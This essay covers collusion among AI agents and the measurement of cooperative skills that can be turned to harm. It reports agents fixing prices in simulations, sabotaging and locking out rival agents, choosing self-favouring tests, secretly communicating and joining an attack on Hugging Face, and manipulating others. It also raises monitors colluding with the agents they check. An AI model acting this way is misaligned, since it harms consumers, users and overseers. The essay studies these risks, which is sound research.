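### Do AI agents fix prices?

Fairly simple programs can learn to keep prices high without being told to collude. Calvano and colleagues showed this in 2020 with Q-learning, a form of trial-and-error learning, in repeated price competition between sellers, as *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) recounts. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) cites growing evidence that pricing algorithms can also raise prices in practice. But as its title indicates, high prices can come from sellers optimising with a mistaken model, so they don't prove that the sellers have learned to cooperate.

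Language models can reach an agreement much faster. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three to eight agents sold goods with identical wholesale costs, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board. Yet in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, agents all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time, which ruined their rewards. Skill at fixing prices evidently doesn't guarantee success in the games that testers usually use to measure cooperation.

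Andon Labs, which tests agents by having them run simulated businesses, found similar behaviour in a less restricted setting. Its *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion when it competed with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5. In other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), which covers a later test, notes that a simulation doesn't prove what a model would do in a live business.

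According to Anderson, Anthropic attributed the cartels and other misconduct in these simulations partly to business training and partly to training models to resist adversarial agents. When Anthropic left this out of Opus 4.8's training, the behaviour disappeared. Andon Labs says only that Opus 4.8 had largely dropped the deceptive and power-seeking tactics of earlier models. Cooperative agents need some resistance to exploitation, because an unconditional cooperator scores 0 against every defector, but training for that resistance may have made these models worse for everybody else.

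Harm to outsiders doesn't require an agreement. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes research on "vertical tacit collusion", where platforms and sellers independently learn complementary ways to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents. Consumers lose even though nobody conspired against them, so a search for suspicious messages would find nothing.

Cooperation among agents can also harm outsiders who are not customers. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated with one another in July 2026, and about 700 took part in an attack on an outside company, Hugging Face.

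### Measuring collusion

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Colosseum*, tried to measure collusion inside teams that are supposed to share one goal. Their agents assigned software jobs, arranged hospital patient transfers or scheduled meetings. The researchers gave some agents the chance to form a coalition, then used these measures:

- **overall regret**: how far the whole team's reward fell short of the reference result
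- **coalition advantage**: the average regret of agents outside the coalition, minus the average regret of those inside it
- **judge score**: a language model's rating, from 0 to 5, of how collusive the agents' messages were

Coalition advantage is how much greater the outsiders' regret is than the colluders'. An agent's regret is the extra reward it could have got by changing only its own action. If each colluder could have got 1 more and each outsider 4 more, the coalition's advantage is 3.

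In the main experiment, two agents had a private channel but no instruction to collude. Compared with runs where all agents used a public channel, coalition advantage rose in 11 of 19 models, and the judge score rose by at least one point in 2. When the prompt told the pair to maximise their joint reward, both counts were 15.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude without prompting. The count of 11 is weak evidence for this. If the channel made no difference and each model were equally likely to show a rise or a fall, 11 or more would show a rise about a third of the time. One message they present as unprompted collusion includes the line "Let's avoid duplicates and cover more ground!", which sounds like ordinary teamwork. They acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of having an extra channel. The result for prompted agents is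 much harder to explain by chance.

Agents' messages often didn't match their actions. Some agents planned to collude and then chose harmless actions, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Others gained an advantage without sending any messages the judge rated as suspicious. Models with larger increases in coalition advantage didn't tend to have larger increases in the judge score.

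Collusion can also go unnoticed when only the team's total reward is measured. In the hospital tests, the researchers told some coalitions to benefit themselves without lowering the overall reward. Coalitions that included the agent controlling shared resources usually gained an advantage while overall regret stayed at the level of an honest team. Coalitions of ordinary departments found this harder because they had fewer actions available.

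But coalition advantage would give the wrong answer for the two price-fixing sellers. A buyer who faces a price of £5 can't do better by acting differently, so the buyers have no regret. Each seller could earn 3 more by undercutting the other. Fixing the price therefore lowers the coalition's advantage from 0 to −3, although the sellers have gained 6 and the buyers have lost 9. Nakamura and colleagues designed the measure for teams, not markets, but the same problem could arise in a team if colluders took all the easy jobs and the others did as well as they could with the rest. Comparing each party's payoff with what it got before the collusion would avoid this.

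The researchers also tested auditing the private channel and checking agents' claims before others relied on them. Both remedies significantly reduced collusion. But they require knowing where to look for it, and the experiments assumed that the tester already knew which agents belonged to the coalition.

### Skills with more than one use

A group can also suffer when its members use cooperative skills against each other. Dafoe and colleagues warned in 2020 that some cooperative capabilities are closely related to coercive ones, and that agents might learn the two together.

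Understanding a partner's preferences can help an agent find a deal that suits both, but it can also help the agent tell a lie the partner will believe. In *Colosseum*, colluding agents tried several ways of persuading others, and the most consistently effective was to present a poor choice as helpful and in the listener's interest. Claiming authority or offering favours sometimes backfired, because several colluders went after the same job.

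The ability to make binding commitments can also harm others. Suppose a supplier demands an extra £4 from a shop and threatens to cancel a delivery if the shop refuses. Cancelling would cost the shop £6 and the supplier £1. The shop can safely ignore the threat, because the supplier would only lose money by carrying it out. But if the supplier can bind itself to cancel, the shop does better by paying. The same ability that lets two players escape the prisoner's dilemma here lets the supplier take £4 from the shop. If the shop has already bound itself never to pay, the supplier has to cancel, and they lose £7 between them.

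A truce between agents can favor one of them. Anthropic had three copies of a model convert the same program, each into a different programming language. The copies didn't know about each other at first, and they began sabotaging one another's work. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, but Mythos models often locked out the other agents before making peace.

In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a contest and keep whichever version performed best. The agent working in the language Rust considered which tests would look neutral but probably favour Rust. The losing agents accepted the result and gave up on what their users had asked for. These runs were successes if we measure success by counting truces, and they were probably better than endless sabotage. But two of the three users didn't get the program they wanted, and they had no part in the agreement.

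### Differential progress

In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI* (2022), Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin argued that skills that make an agent successful among others can reduce social welfare, even if they are central to cooperation. They therefore wanted the Foundation to focus its support on research into skills that robustly raise welfare, and to avoid those that are dangerously dual-use, meaning that people or agents can readily use them for harm as well as good. They called this "differential progress on cooperative intelligence". They also argued that nobody can tell whether such progress is happening without a rigorous definition and measure, and presented early work on both.

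The Cooperative AI Foundation adopted the idea and says it wants significant progress on capabilities that raise welfare in a wide range of environments, relative to progress on capabilities useful for deception, manipulation or disempowering others. The standard is relative, so research can meet it even if it advances some dual-use skills, as long as it advances the beneficial ones more.

It is hard to find skills that meet this standard. The ability to make binding commitments raises total welfare by 4 in the prisoner's dilemma, from 2 to 6, but lowers it by 7 when the supplier threatens a shop that won't pay. If agents faced only these two situations, commitment would raise average welfare only if more than 7/11 of them, or about 64%, were prisoner's dilemmas. Nobody knows the mix of helpful and harmful situations that deployed agents will face. A robustly beneficial skill would be one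 whose value depended little on that mix.

A reader's comment on *Cooperative AI*, the 2024 post that contains Tilli's definition, suggests some candidates from the Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda, including surrogate goals. An agent with a surrogate goal responds to threats against something unimportant as it would to threats against what its principal values. Carrying out a threat against the unimportant thing does little damage. The comment also suggests that an agent optimised for building trust probably couldn't be the best at lying. This is a guess drawn mainly from human character, but if it's true, training could favour one over the other.

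Some settings also depend on agents not cooperating. If a company uses one agent to check another's work, the check fails if the two agree to cover for each other. Another commenter on the same post worried that more cooperative agents might defeat safety arrangements in this way. Tilli agreed, and said that research on cooperative AI often studies collusion too.

She answers the broader objection by saying that these skills are being developed anyway, outside cooperative AI. She thinks the field should study them as they emerge and find ways to promote their beneficial uses, while taking extreme care. Recent events support her claim that the skills are already being developed. Anderson says AI companies are already training agents to work as subordinates of other agents, and that commercial incentives will probably lead to more complex training. OpenAI believes such training contributed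 to its agents' readiness to defer to one another in the Hugging Face incident. Training that rewards agents for their individual contribution to a group could instead encourage them to claim credit for others' work, and competitive training could encourage exploitation.

This is a good reason to study the skills, but it doesn't justify every project that improves them. Developers can train agents on a public benchmark, and one that counts only the players' payoffs may speed up the development of agents that are good at price-fixing. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities* leaves open how far differential development is possible. The foundation says it is particularly likely to fund definitions and metrics that distinguish desirable uses of a capability from undesirable ones.

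### Who benefits and who pays

CoopEval's scores cover only the agents in each game. In a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Emanuel Tewolde says that evaluators also need to ask who benefits and who is harmed.

A tester could start by including people who are affected by the agents' choices but make none of their own, such as the buyers in a pricing test or the three users in Anthropic's programming test. The tester could then report the agents' payoffs, the outsiders' payoffs and the total. In the example of the two sellers, the tester would report a gain of 6 for the sellers, a loss of 9 for the buyers and an overall loss of 3. No test can track every effect, but counting the harm to even the most obvious victims would stop a cartel from getting a perfect score.

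The payoffs within the group need the same treatment, especially when one partner is weaker. Tewolde and his colleagues are studying whether cooperation can survive the arrival of stronger agents without exposing weaker ones to exploitation. Suppose an agent bargains over two deals, one worth 6 to it and 4 to its partner, the other worth 10 and 1. It settles for the first deal with an equally skilled partner but gets the second with a weaker one. The higher total, 11 instead of 10, makes the agent look more cooperative with the weaker partner, even though that partner receives 1 instead of 4.

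The tester can check whether the agent's skill caused this by having the same weak partner bargain with a less skilled agent. If the partner then gets 3 instead of 1, it gets 2 less when it bargains with the more skilled agent, even though both deals leave it better off than no deal.
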